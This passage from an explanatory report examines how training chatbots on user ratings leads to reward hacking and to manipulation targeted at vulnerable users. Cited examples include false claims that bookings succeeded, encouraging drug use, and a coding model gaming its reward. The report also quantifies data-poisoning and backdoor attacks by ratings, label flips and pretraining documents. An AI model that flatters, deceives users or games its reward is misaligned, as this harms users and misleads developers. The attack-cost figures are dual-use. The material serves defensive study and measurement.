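| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rise in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason, saying goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

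The reward model was very good at its narrow task of predicting user approval. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when real users tried them. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals.

Han and colleagues thought a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. For future work, they suggested rewarding Love only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. In the vitamin example, a minimum primary score of 0.65 would rule out the flattering answer however much users liked it. It wouldn't help in the quarrel example, because both answers score above 0.65.

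### When a few users reward bad advice

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by training chatbots on ratings from users simulated by a second language model. After each round of conversations, the researchers labelled the best-rated ones thumbs up and the worst-rated ones thumbs down, tuned the chatbot on these labels, and repeated the process with the updated version.

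The experiments used four settings, in which users wanted support for a harmful habit, advice on whether to do something risky, answers to political questions, or help booking a trip or a restaurant table. The main chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned to encourage drug use and to agree with extreme political views. When the booking system failed, it told users, who couldn't see the error message, that their booking had gone through. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't make much difference.

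At first, every simulated user's ratings rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made the harmful-habit setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to give those users bad advice and to treat the rest properly. It could tell them apart using notes about each user's history and character. In one pair of examples, a chef admits to shouting at his staff and wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to assert his dominance.

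An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 30% of the time, while the other 2% approve of honest answers 40% of the time and flattering ones 90% of the time. Overall approval is 79.2% if everyone gets honest answers and 31.2% if everyone gets flattery. It is highest, at 80.2%, if the chatbot flatters only the 2%. The example company would see a one-point improvement while about 20,000 of its users got bad advice. This behavior is a backdoor triggered by how users describe themselves, even though no attacker planted it.

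The remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. The harmful behaviour persisted even when standard safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests could have believed it had solved the problem. In the version where 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were about the same as before the chatbot was trained on ratings.

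They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking. After the booking tool failed, for example, the chatbot told a user who was worried about reading subtitles at a film festival how tiring they could be. The filter missed much of this subtler manipulation. In the harmful-habit and political settings, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from the borderline cases that remained.

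No real person rated anything in the simulation, and the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice. The notes made vulnerable users unusually easy to recognise, though follow-up tests with half the users vulnerable suggested that subtler differences could also serve as cues. OpenAI and Meta had a separate primary reward to counteract the ratings, but the main experiments did not. The study shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often real products develop such behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers, which is plausible given the evidence from Claude's ratings.

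### Why use ratings at all

A company could avoid these problems by ignoring ratings, but it would lose information that it can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI still regards ratings as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also know things that expert labellers don't, such as whether they have an oven for the recipe they were given. Han and colleagues also note that experts who follow a developer's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. If the example company relied only on pharmacists, it might build an assistant whose answers are always correct but too hard for users to understand.

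Ratings are also free and keep arriving, so they can reveal a new fault within hours of a release, whereas a round of expert labelling takes time to organise. Ratings can also help a model adapt to individual tastes. Williams and colleagues list most of these advantages, although they regard their results as evidence against training on user feedback. Labellers can be deceived too, but a model usually has no information about the particular labeller who will judge it, so it can't learn to treat gullible labellers differently.

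The value of a rating depends on whether the user can check what is being rated. Users of the example assistant can tell whether an answer was clear, too long or relevant to their question. They are poor judges of drug interactions and of whether they were right in an argument. The company can therefore give ratings substantial weight on style, very little on medical facts, and none on who was right in an argument. Outside training, thumbs-down ratings can also give experts a list of answers to inspect, but the list will contain few flattering answers because the users who receive them are mostly pleased.

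### What developers do now

Some developers learn from what users do with an answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI assistants, designed a reward for Tab, its tool that suggests code as the programmer types. The reward encourages suggestions the programmer accepts and discourages showing those the programmer doesn't. Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, which edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. By March 2026, AI Beat was discussing it in *The agent learns to dodge*.

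In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit that remains is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up because the programmer has had a chance to run it. This evidence is still incomplete, since code with a security hole can stay in place for years.

Composer also found ways around the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor now counts these examples as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the editing rate dropping and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with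 when the users are real than when they are simulated. Their argument is convincing when a coding tool stops writing code, but less so when a chatbot's users enjoy being misled.

Measuring flattery requires evidence other than user approval. Cheng and colleagues count how often a model explicitly endorses what a user has done, as a share of all answers that clearly endorse it or decline to, and compare this rate with that of human answers to the same questions. Across 11 models, the rate was on average 49% higher than for humans. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. A company can run such a test before each release. The human answers come from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and probably reflect American norms, so the test is better for comparing models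 than for deciding exactly how agreeable a model should be.

For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers also tested a standard reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 questions designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had another model mark the answers that did so. They then checked whether such answers became more common when the reward model picked the best of a growing number of candidates. The share barely changed. The reward model therefore didn't strongly favour the behaviour, as raw thumbs ratings might have, but it didn't discourage it either. The marking was noisy, and the questions were artificial.

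The example company can use the same method to choose its weight on ratings. It collects several hundred questions about health and personal conflicts, generates many answers to each and asks experts to mark the flattering ones. It then calculates each answer's combined reward with ratings weighted at 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, and checks which answers score highest. If flattering answers start to score highest more often at 10%, the weight should stay below that for these subjects. This costs far less than training a model at each weight, but the company should still train two or three versions, as Meta did, because training can produce ways of raising the reward that appear in none of the existing answers. It should repeat the check whenever it adds or reweights any other reward.

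OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The aim is sensible, but measuring it by whether people come back has the same weakness as thumbs ratings. At Meta, new users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more willing to use a chatbot again. The example company could instead ask a random sample of users, a week or a month later, what they did with an answer and how it turned out. This would catch advice that people come to regret. But someone who still believes a false claim about vitamins will report that all is well, so a pharmacist has to check the facts.

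## Estimating how few hostile inputs can change a model

Once the company behind the example assistant has chosen a weight for user ratings, it needs to know how many false ratings would change an answer. That depends on how many honest users have rated the same subject. Suppose seven honest users prefer an answer that suggests seeing a doctor and three prefer one that recommends a brand of vitamins. Four hostile votes for the brand would produce a tie. If the honest vote were 7,000 to 3,000, a tie would take 4,000 hostile votes.

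The attackers' share of the final vote is 29% in both cases (4 of 14, or 4,000 of 14,000). A company that tracked only the share would treat the two attacks as equal, although almost anyone can organise four accounts and few people can organise 4,000. The count alone can also mislead, because a thousand hostile votes would easily decide the small vote but only move the large one to 7,000 against 4,000.

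The reward model's scores follow the same pattern. If it is trained only on these votes, the standard formula makes one answer's lead over the other equal to the natural logarithm of the vote ratio. At 7 to 3, or 7,000 to 3,000, the doctor answer leads by 0.85. Four hostile votes reduce that lead to zero in the small vote, while a thousand reduce it only to 0.56 in the large one, so the model still learns to prefer the doctor answer.

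### Thin topics

A service with many ratings can still have very few on any one subject. Suppose the assistant's 9,990 honest raters each vote once between two answers, with their votes spread evenly over 1,000 subjects and split about 7 to 3 on each. The 1,000 hostile accounts could tie the vote on 250 subjects in a month by casting four votes on each. If everyone voted on one question instead, the same accounts would only cut the majority from 70% to 64%. In practice, people ask a few questions constantly and most questions rarely, so many subjects would have fewer than ten votes.

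Topics with few votes are also noisy without any attack. If 70% of users prefer the doctor answer and ten randomly chosen users vote, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer will choose it. A tied vote is therefore poor evidence of manipulation, and an attacker will sometimes need fewer than four votes.

This arithmetic is only a starting point, because ratings on one subject can change a model's answers on others. Honest ratings on answers about medicines and doctors also affect what the assistant says about vitamins, which gives topics with few ratings some protection. Hostile ratings can also affect neighbouring subjects. Researchers have to poison models and measure the result to find out how many hostile ratings it takes to change one.

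### Describing the attacker

The company should write down who the attacker is, along with their access, aim and budget, because a number such as "200 hostile ratings" means little without those details.

Access covers what the attacker can change and what they can see. A user of the example assistant chooses the question and the rating, but the model writes the answer. A contractor who writes example answers controls both sides of the conversation. Someone who publishes web pages may get text into the data a developer first trains a model on. Many theoretical studies also assume that the attacker, unlike an ordinary user, can see the training data and knows the training method.

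The number of false judgements an attacker needs also depends on whether they add to the honest ones or replace them. Adding four votes ties a 7 to 3 vote, but so does switching two, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Hostile accounts on an open rating button add votes. A hostile worker in a paid labelling team does something closer to switching them, since the company would otherwise have given the same comparison to someone honest. A company running a fixed labelling project should therefore assume that about half as many false labels would do the same damage.

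The aim should be specific enough to test, so it should state the behaviour, which questions should produce it, and how often. An example is "Make the assistant mention the brand in a fifth of its answers about tiredness, without lowering its general test scores."

The attacker's budget should include both the number of hostile ratings and their share of a specified total. If an attacker has 1,000 accounts and each rates one answer a month, six months produce 6,000 hostile ratings. Against 59,940 honest ratings, that is a share of 9.1%, the same as after one month. If all the hostile ratings are on answers about vitamins, which get about 100 honest ratings a month, they outnumber the honest ones 6,000 to 600. Pooling six months of ratings gives the attacker six times as much power if the count determines the outcome, but no more power if the share does.

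### Poisoning a model with ratings alone

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with roughly the access of an ordinary user. Their main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, a freely available chatbot with 7 billion parameters. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training items were hostile, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The hostile ratings rewarded the claim that an invented animal exists, a false piece of financial news, or insecure computer code.

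The researchers measured success with two tests. In one, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement, or between secure and insecure code. In the other, it answered an open question and another language model judged the answer. The results here are from the later version of the paper.

| What the hostile ratings rewarded | Two-choice test | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | no lasting effect |
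| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | no lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, as is usual with targeted poisoning.

The two-choice results are less alarming than they look. A model that picks at random is wrong half the time, so a score of 51% could mean only that it had become unsure whether the animal exists. The 81% for financial news is harder to explain that way, but the model chose the false news a third of the time before any poisoning. Real users also rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared statements.

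Open questions are a better guide to what users would see, and the attack on facts mostly failed on them. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 items with 10% to 40% of them hostile, and the model went back to its original answers. The false content appeared only in a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile items out of 10,000, in 16% of answers. The insecure code attack needed only 200 hostile items. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does occasionally than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned. If so, the example company has reason to worry, because recommending a real vitamin brand is more like writing insecure code than describing an invented animal.

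The attacker's access mattered more than the number of items. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, as the same 10% of 2,000 items, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open answers. A limit that works against ordinary users may therefore fail against a contractor who writes example answers.

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of hostile and ordinary data in the financial news test. They found a statistically significant effect from 100 hostile items, and concluded that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of hostile items rather than their share of the data. They attribute this to hostile ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other matters and do little to counteract them.

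One of the key figures behind this conclusion is uncertain. The later version, *LLM Hypnosis*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for 2026, reports 73% success with 100 hostile items to 10,000 ordinary ones. The 2025 version reports the same success rate with 1,000 hostile items per 10,000, a tenfold difference in the quantity a company needs to know. The published starting rates for the invented animal also disagree, with 0.05% in one place and 5% in another, possibly because someone wrote the fraction 0.05 as a percentage. The rise to 51% is large either way, but it is a thousandfold increase from the first rate and a tenfold increase from the second.

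The researchers assembled the hostile records themselves rather than attacking a real service. No honest users were rating answers about the invented animal and voting the other way, so the test resembled an attack on a topic that very few people rate. The attack was much weaker under direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes the model directly on comparisons. The effect there was 11% in the two-choice test and 5% on open questions, compared with 51% to 65% with the thumbs-based method, although the researchers call the attack comparable under DPO. The study shows that ratings can change more than a model's style, but its numbers are too uncertain to serve as a safety limit.

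### Two hundred and fifty documents

A much larger experiment also provides evidence that the number of hostile inputs can matter more than their share of the training data. It poisoned models during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents taught the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish whenever a particular cue appeared.

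The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but on the same number of poisoned documents. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times with different random starting points, making 72 models in all.

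It took 250 poisoned documents to install the backdoor reliably in models of every size, while 100 were too few for any of them. According to Anthropic, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The share was more than 20 times higher for the smallest model, at about 0.0035%, yet that model reacted less strongly than the others. When the researchers halved or doubled the amount of clean text, the models still began producing gibberish after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

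A developer that relies on a huge dataset to dilute bad documents should take this result seriously. But it applies to one kind of backdoor, chosen because it is harmless and easy to measure straight after pretraining. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier research had found harder to plant. A real attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data and make the backdoor survive later training, which may be harder than writing 250 documents.

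Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model on a smaller set of examples. That makes the result more relevant to the example assistant, but 250 thumbs-up ratings might not be enough, because a rating only approves or disapproves of something the model wrote, while a poisoned document contains the whole text that the attacker wants the model to imitate.

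### When more honest data helps

Theoretical work on preference tuning seems to point the other way. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to make the trained model behave almost exactly as intended. It assumes a strong attacker, who has full knowledge of the existing data and the training method and can find pairs of answers that differ in whatever way is most useful. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises the result: the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If 1,000 were enough against 10,000 honest comparisons, an attacker would need roughly 10,000 against 100,000.

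Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control the model's answers in general, a far more ambitious aim than that of the attacker in the pretraining study. Any honest comparison can work against this aim. A backdoor changes answers only when a rare cue is present, and ordinary data contains almost nothing about how to respond to that cue.

Yang and colleagues' own work makes it possible to put this in numbers. They study an attacker who reverses existing labels instead of adding new ones. The model they analyse is simplified, with each answer's score depending on a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that a successful attack needs

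number of reversed labels ≥ (G − e) / 2β

where G measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target, e is the amount of pull the attacker can tolerate, and β is a training setting that determines how far each comparison can move the model. One reversed label can shift the total pull by at most 2β, so the attacker needs enough of them to cancel G.

The vote of 7 to 3 is a small example of this. If the attacker wants the reward model to score the two answers equally, each vote at equal scores pulls towards its own side with a strength of 0.5. Seven votes against three therefore leave a net pull of 2 towards the doctor answer. The attacker can cancel it by reversing two votes, which shifts the pull by 1 each, or by adding four votes, which shifts it by 0.5 each.

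If the vote is 7,000 to 3,000, the attacker needs 2,000 reversals or 4,000 new votes to cancel the majority's lead. Collecting another 10,000 votes on holiday plans would not change those numbers, because holiday plans have no bearing on the vitamin question. More honest data makes an attack harder only if it bears on the behaviour the attacker wants to change. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the theory and the experiments, although real language models are far more complicated than the one in the proof.

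The formula gives a minimum, so an attacker may need many more reversals, and in some datasets no set of reversals will work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also derives conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. A follow-up, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026), assumes the attacker reverses at most K labels and builds a defence on that assumption. The company has to estimate K. If the estimate is too high, the defence discards or discounts more honest comparisons than it needs to, and if it is too low, the guarantee no longer covers the attack.

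### How much an attacker can save

An attacker who knows the data can choose which labels to reverse. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, measured how much this helps. They started with an existing attack that reversed 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. They then looked for a smaller set of reversals that should have the same effect, and trained three language models on the resulting data.

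On a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons, the attack could work with 20% to 30% fewer reversed labels, depending on the model. The original attack needed about 8,000 reversed labels, and the smallest version needed about 5,600. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and there was none on a dataset of fewer than 4,000. In a large dataset, the model learns much the same thing from many of the comparisons, so an attacker can pick the most useful ones to reverse.

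On the largest dataset, the attack with fewer false labels lengthened answers less than the original did. For one model, the increase in length fell from 55% to 27%. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows how the reward model works and that training reaches the best possible fit. Even so, if the example company finds in its own experiment that an attack takes 1,000 false labels, it shouldn't treat 900 as safe, because a better-informed attacker might need only 700.

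### Collective action

Not every coordinated group wants to do harm. Delivery drivers might agree to report their work in a way that changes how an app assigns jobs, and artists might try to stop a model from imitating them. The mathematics is much the same whatever the motive. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that such collectives, like attackers, change data strategically to steer a learning system.

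Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), worked out how much influence a group of a given size can be sure of. Suppose its members supply a share α of the training data. They all put some recognisable signal in their items and attach the label they want the model to learn. Success is the share of items carrying the signal to which the trained model then gives that label. For a model that fits its training data perfectly,

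success ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

Here ξ is the share of everyone else's items that carry the same signal. Δ is the largest margin by which another label is more common than the group's label among those items. If 70% of them have one other label and 30% have the group's, Δ is 0.4.

The expression ξ × (1 − α) / α is the number of ordinary items with the signal for each item from the group. If the group has 1,000 members, 100 ordinary items carry the signal, and Δ is 0.4, the group is guaranteed at least 96% success. With 1,000 such items the guarantee falls to 60%, and with 2,500 or more it disappears. Enlarging the dataset doesn't change the guarantee if the added items don't carry the signal.

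The bound is conservative. If 100 ordinary items are all identical and split 70 to 30, 41 group items would be enough to reverse the majority, but the formula guarantees only 2% success because it also has to cover less favourable cases, such as ordinary items concentrated where the group has little data. A guarantee of zero therefore doesn't mean that a group will fail. The researchers tested the theory by training a language model to sort tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs by skill, and found that very small groups could have a large effect.

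For a cue that never occurs in ordinary text, ξ is zero and the formula predicts that a group of any size will succeed completely. But real models don't fit their data perfectly. They need a certain number of examples to learn something, and 100 documents were too few in the pretraining study. The formula is also about labels, so it is only a rough guide for ratings, where the attacker can't write the answers. The example company can still use it to find weak points by comparing the number of honest ratings on each subject it cares about with the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly control.

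### Attacks on several stages of training

Most experiments poison only one stage of training. Sanderson and colleagues studied an attacker who can poison two. They first trained language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and then tuned the models on human preferences. The attacker wanted the final model to comply with harmful requests whenever a particular cue was present.

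Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time before preference tuning. Clean preference tuning then reduced its success rate to almost zero, so a company that tested the model at that point could reasonably have thought the backdoor was gone. But it came back when the researchers also reversed some of the preference labels.

When the smallest model was trained with DPO, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect on the final model if the preference data was clean. Reversing 1.5% of the preference labels and leaving the refusals clean gave a 92.8% success rate. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and reversing 1% of the preference labels gave 100%.

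The researchers give both successful attacks the same total budget of 1.5%, but that total adds percentages of different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is only about 23 examples, while the 1% is a share of a separate collection of comparisons. The total therefore doesn't show how many items the attacker had to change. A company comparing such attacks should convert every share into a count, then consider how hard each kind of item is to poison. An example answer that complies with a harmful request is probably easier to spot than a reversed preference.

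Sanderson and colleagues also tested the classic method, which trains a separate reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. Reversing 5% of the preference labels had almost no effect unless the example answers were poisoned too. The two attacks together succeeded on the larger models, but the researchers report that they failed on the smallest one. In this experiment the classic method was harder to poison than DPO. But Nika and colleagues' theory suggests that DPO can keep a model under attack closer to its starting point when the attacker's target is far away. Neither method is safer in every case, so a company can't prevent poisoning just by choosing one over the other.

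The strongest results all involve one attacker using the same cue throughout. Attackers who work independently don't automatically help each other. When two of them used different cues, the later one had more influence, and the cue planted in the example answers had only a small effect with DPO and no measurable effect with reinforcement learning.

If the example company uses highly rated conversations as example answers and also tunes the model on ratings, it could unintentionally let the same 1,000 hostile accounts influence both stages. The company should estimate how many hostile inputs an attacker could supply across the whole sequence, including earlier rounds of training on user data, because a model that looks clean after one round may still contain harmful behavior that the next round can revive.

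### Public campaigns and search results

People can also try to influence a chatbot by posting in public. A vitamin seller might fill a web forum with praise for its brand, and protesters might flood the forum with false claims to spoil AI companies' data. If the chatbot then repeats the posts, it may have found them in a web search, and the model itself may not have changed.

Misleading a search and poisoning a model take very different numbers of posts. A single page can change an answer if the search system ranks it highly, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. The page competes only with the handful of others on the same subject, so topics with little coverage are vulnerable here too. Posts change the model itself only if a developer collects them, keeps them after filtering and trains on them, which usually takes months.

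The company can tell the cases apart by asking the same questions with search switched on and switched off. If the brand appears in 40% of answers with search and 2% without it, and the rate without search is unchanged since before the campaign, the posts have affected what the assistant reads, but there is no sign that they have changed what it has learned. A rise with search switched off would be evidence of learning, provided the company is testing a newly trained version and has checked that the assistant isn't drawing on stored notes from earlier conversations.

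Campaigners' reports rarely include such a comparison. A screenshot of a chatbot repeating a planted joke proves that the joke reached the chatbot, but doesn't show how many posts it would take to poison the next model. The count from a search experiment shouldn't be used to estimate the size of a training attack, though a company that trains on its assistant's past answers has to consider both kinds of attack.

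### Estimating the number for one's own system

Published thresholds depend so much on the model and on the attacker's access and aim that the company should measure its own. It can train small test versions of the assistant on mixtures of honest ratings and simulated hostile ones, in a system isolated from customers. It has to vary both the number of hostile ratings and their share of the total to separate the two effects. The table shows one possible set of tests, with the hostile share in each.

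| Hostile ratings | With 10,000 honest ratings | With 100,000 honest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 9.1% |

If 1,000 hostile ratings have the same effect in both columns, the effect depends on their number, and collecting more honest ratings of the same kind won't help. If it takes 10,000 in the right-hand column to match the effect of 1,000 in the left, the effect depends on their share of all ratings, and more honest ratings do protect the model. The result may lie in between. The company should also repeat the test with all the additional honest ratings about the subject under attack, since those are most likely to oppose the attacker.

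The versions with no hostile ratings are essential because a model that already recommends the brand in 5% of its answers needs a different comparison from one that never does, as the figures for false financial news show. The company should train each version several times, because results vary by chance between runs, and judge the models mainly by their answers to open questions. It needs about 430 answers from each version to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in a single comparison.

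The company can afford to run these tests on small models, and the pretraining study gives some hope that the number of hostile inputs needed will be similar for larger ones. But in the multi-stage experiments, larger models were easier to poison with reinforcement learning, so the company should repeat the most worrying combination on a model of the size it plans to release.

Finally, the company can translate the result into accounts and time. If 300 hostile ratings are enough to push the vitamin brand, and each account gives one rating a month, 300 accounts could supply them in one month and 50 accounts could in six. The 1,000 hostile accounts in the example could supply more than three times the ratings needed in a single month. If the tests find no effect even with 1,000 ratings, the company has learned only that one particular attack failed at that size. An attacker who chooses the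 questions more cleverly, or who also tampers with the example answers, might still succeed with fewer.

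## Screening out careless ratings

Careless ratings can be harmless noise, but they can also mislead. Suppose the example company shows raters two answers, A and B. A fifth of the raters aren't paying attention, and 70% of the rest prefer A. If the careless raters click at random, A gets 66% of the votes (80% of raters choose it 70% of the time, and 20% choose it half the time). If they always click the first option and A comes first, it gets 76%. If they all vote for B, perhaps because it is shorter and they want to finish, A gets 56%. In that last case, they lower A's share as much as an equally large group of attackers would, even though they aren't trying to change the assistant.

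### Why random clicks shrink a preference

If a share q of raters click at random and a share p of attentive raters prefer A, then

A's share of votes = (1 − q)p + q/2

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

A's share of votes − 1/2 = (1 − q)(p − 1/2)

A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − q, so A stays ahead on average as long as anyone is paying attention. If q is 0.2, a lead of 20 points becomes 16.

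The company can recover the true preference by dividing the 16 points by 0.8, but this also multiplies the random error by 1.25. Random error falls with the square root of the number of ratings, so the company needs about 1.25², or 1.56, times as many ratings for the same precision. The exact multiple here is 1.67, because votes split 66 to 34 vary slightly more than votes split 70 to 30. Where 1,000 attentive ratings would have been enough, the company needs about 1,670. More ratings don't correct errors from consistent habits, such as always clicking the first option.

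### What random errors do to a trained model

Researchers usually study random errors by flipping a share of the labels. About half of a random clicker's choices will be the option they would have rejected, so 20% random clickers correspond to 10% flipped labels.

Random errors do little harm to preference tuning until they are very common. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tuned a small language model on labels from a larger model that stood in for human judgement. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, a 10-point rise in the error rate lowered the tuned model's win rate against the untuned one by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same rise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped with 45% of labels wrong, but made the model worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

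Newer models show a similar pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and had GPT-5 compare its answers with those from before tuning. The model won 85% of comparisons when tuned on the original labels, which already contained some errors. It won 80% after the researchers flipped a fifth of the labels and 70% after they flipped two fifths. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which is closer to what careless raters do. On a public test where guessing gives 50%, the reward model scored 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, 76% when half were, and 53% when all were.

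Consistent errors are much more harmful than random ones. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, flipped some labels at random and others according to answer length, so that shorter answers tended to win. A rater who wants to finish quickly might produce the same bias. The table shows how often a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these labels with DPO ranked two answers correctly.

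| Labels flipped | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The figures don't fall steadily, so chance probably affected some of them, but the gap at 10% is large. Gao and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters, but not its type. None of the three types they tested consistently favoured a feature such as length, so their conclusion doesn't cover labels flipped by length.

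### Six checks and the people they wrongly reject

Clear instructions prevent bad ratings. If one rater thinks "better" means more accurate and another thinks it means friendlier, both can look careless when the company compares their votes. Instructions should name the quality to judge and give an example. A short quiz can catch people who skipped the instructions, but it will also fail some attentive people who read the language slowly. If the instructions are very detailed, raters start applying the company's taste instead of their own.

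Showing the two answers in random order doesn't require rejecting any raters. Raters who always click the first option then vote for A half the time, so A gets 66% of the votes instead of 76%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result, that errors which fall mainly on one position can have the same effect on a reward model as evenly spread errors at the average rate. This works only if an answer's position is unrelated to its content, so the company must shuffle the answers before raters see them. Swapping the columns in the database afterwards moves each vote along with its answer and leaves A at 76%. Shuffling does not correct for raters who always prefer the shorter answer.

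Random order also helps identify raters who habitually pick the option in a particular position. An attentive rater who judges 20 pairs should pick the first option about ten times. If the company excluded everyone who picked it 18 times or more, it would exclude about two of its 9,990 honest raters by chance.

Questions with known answers, often called attention checks, catch people who aren't reading. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had participants label online posts about well-being in bundles of 30. Each bundle contained three items that told them which label to choose, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. This rule works better when there are more labels to choose from, because someone clicking at random passes half the time with two options but only about 10% of the time with five.

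Suppose the company uses this rule for its two-option vote, and attentive raters get 5% of the checks wrong. Among 1,000 raters, the rule would remove about 100 of the 200 random clickers and six of the 800 attentive raters, raising A's share from 66% to 68%. Ten checks with a pass mark of eight would let through only about 5% of the clickers and reject about 1% of attentive raters, but they would take more of everyone's time. The right answer to a check also has to be beyond dispute, because if the company gets a fact about vitamins wrong, it will reject the pharmacists who answer correctly.

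The company can also show a pair twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. People who always click the first option contradict themselves every time, and random clickers do so half the time. The check misses raters who always choose the shorter answer. Attentive people may change their minds when two answers are almost equally good, so the company should repeat pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

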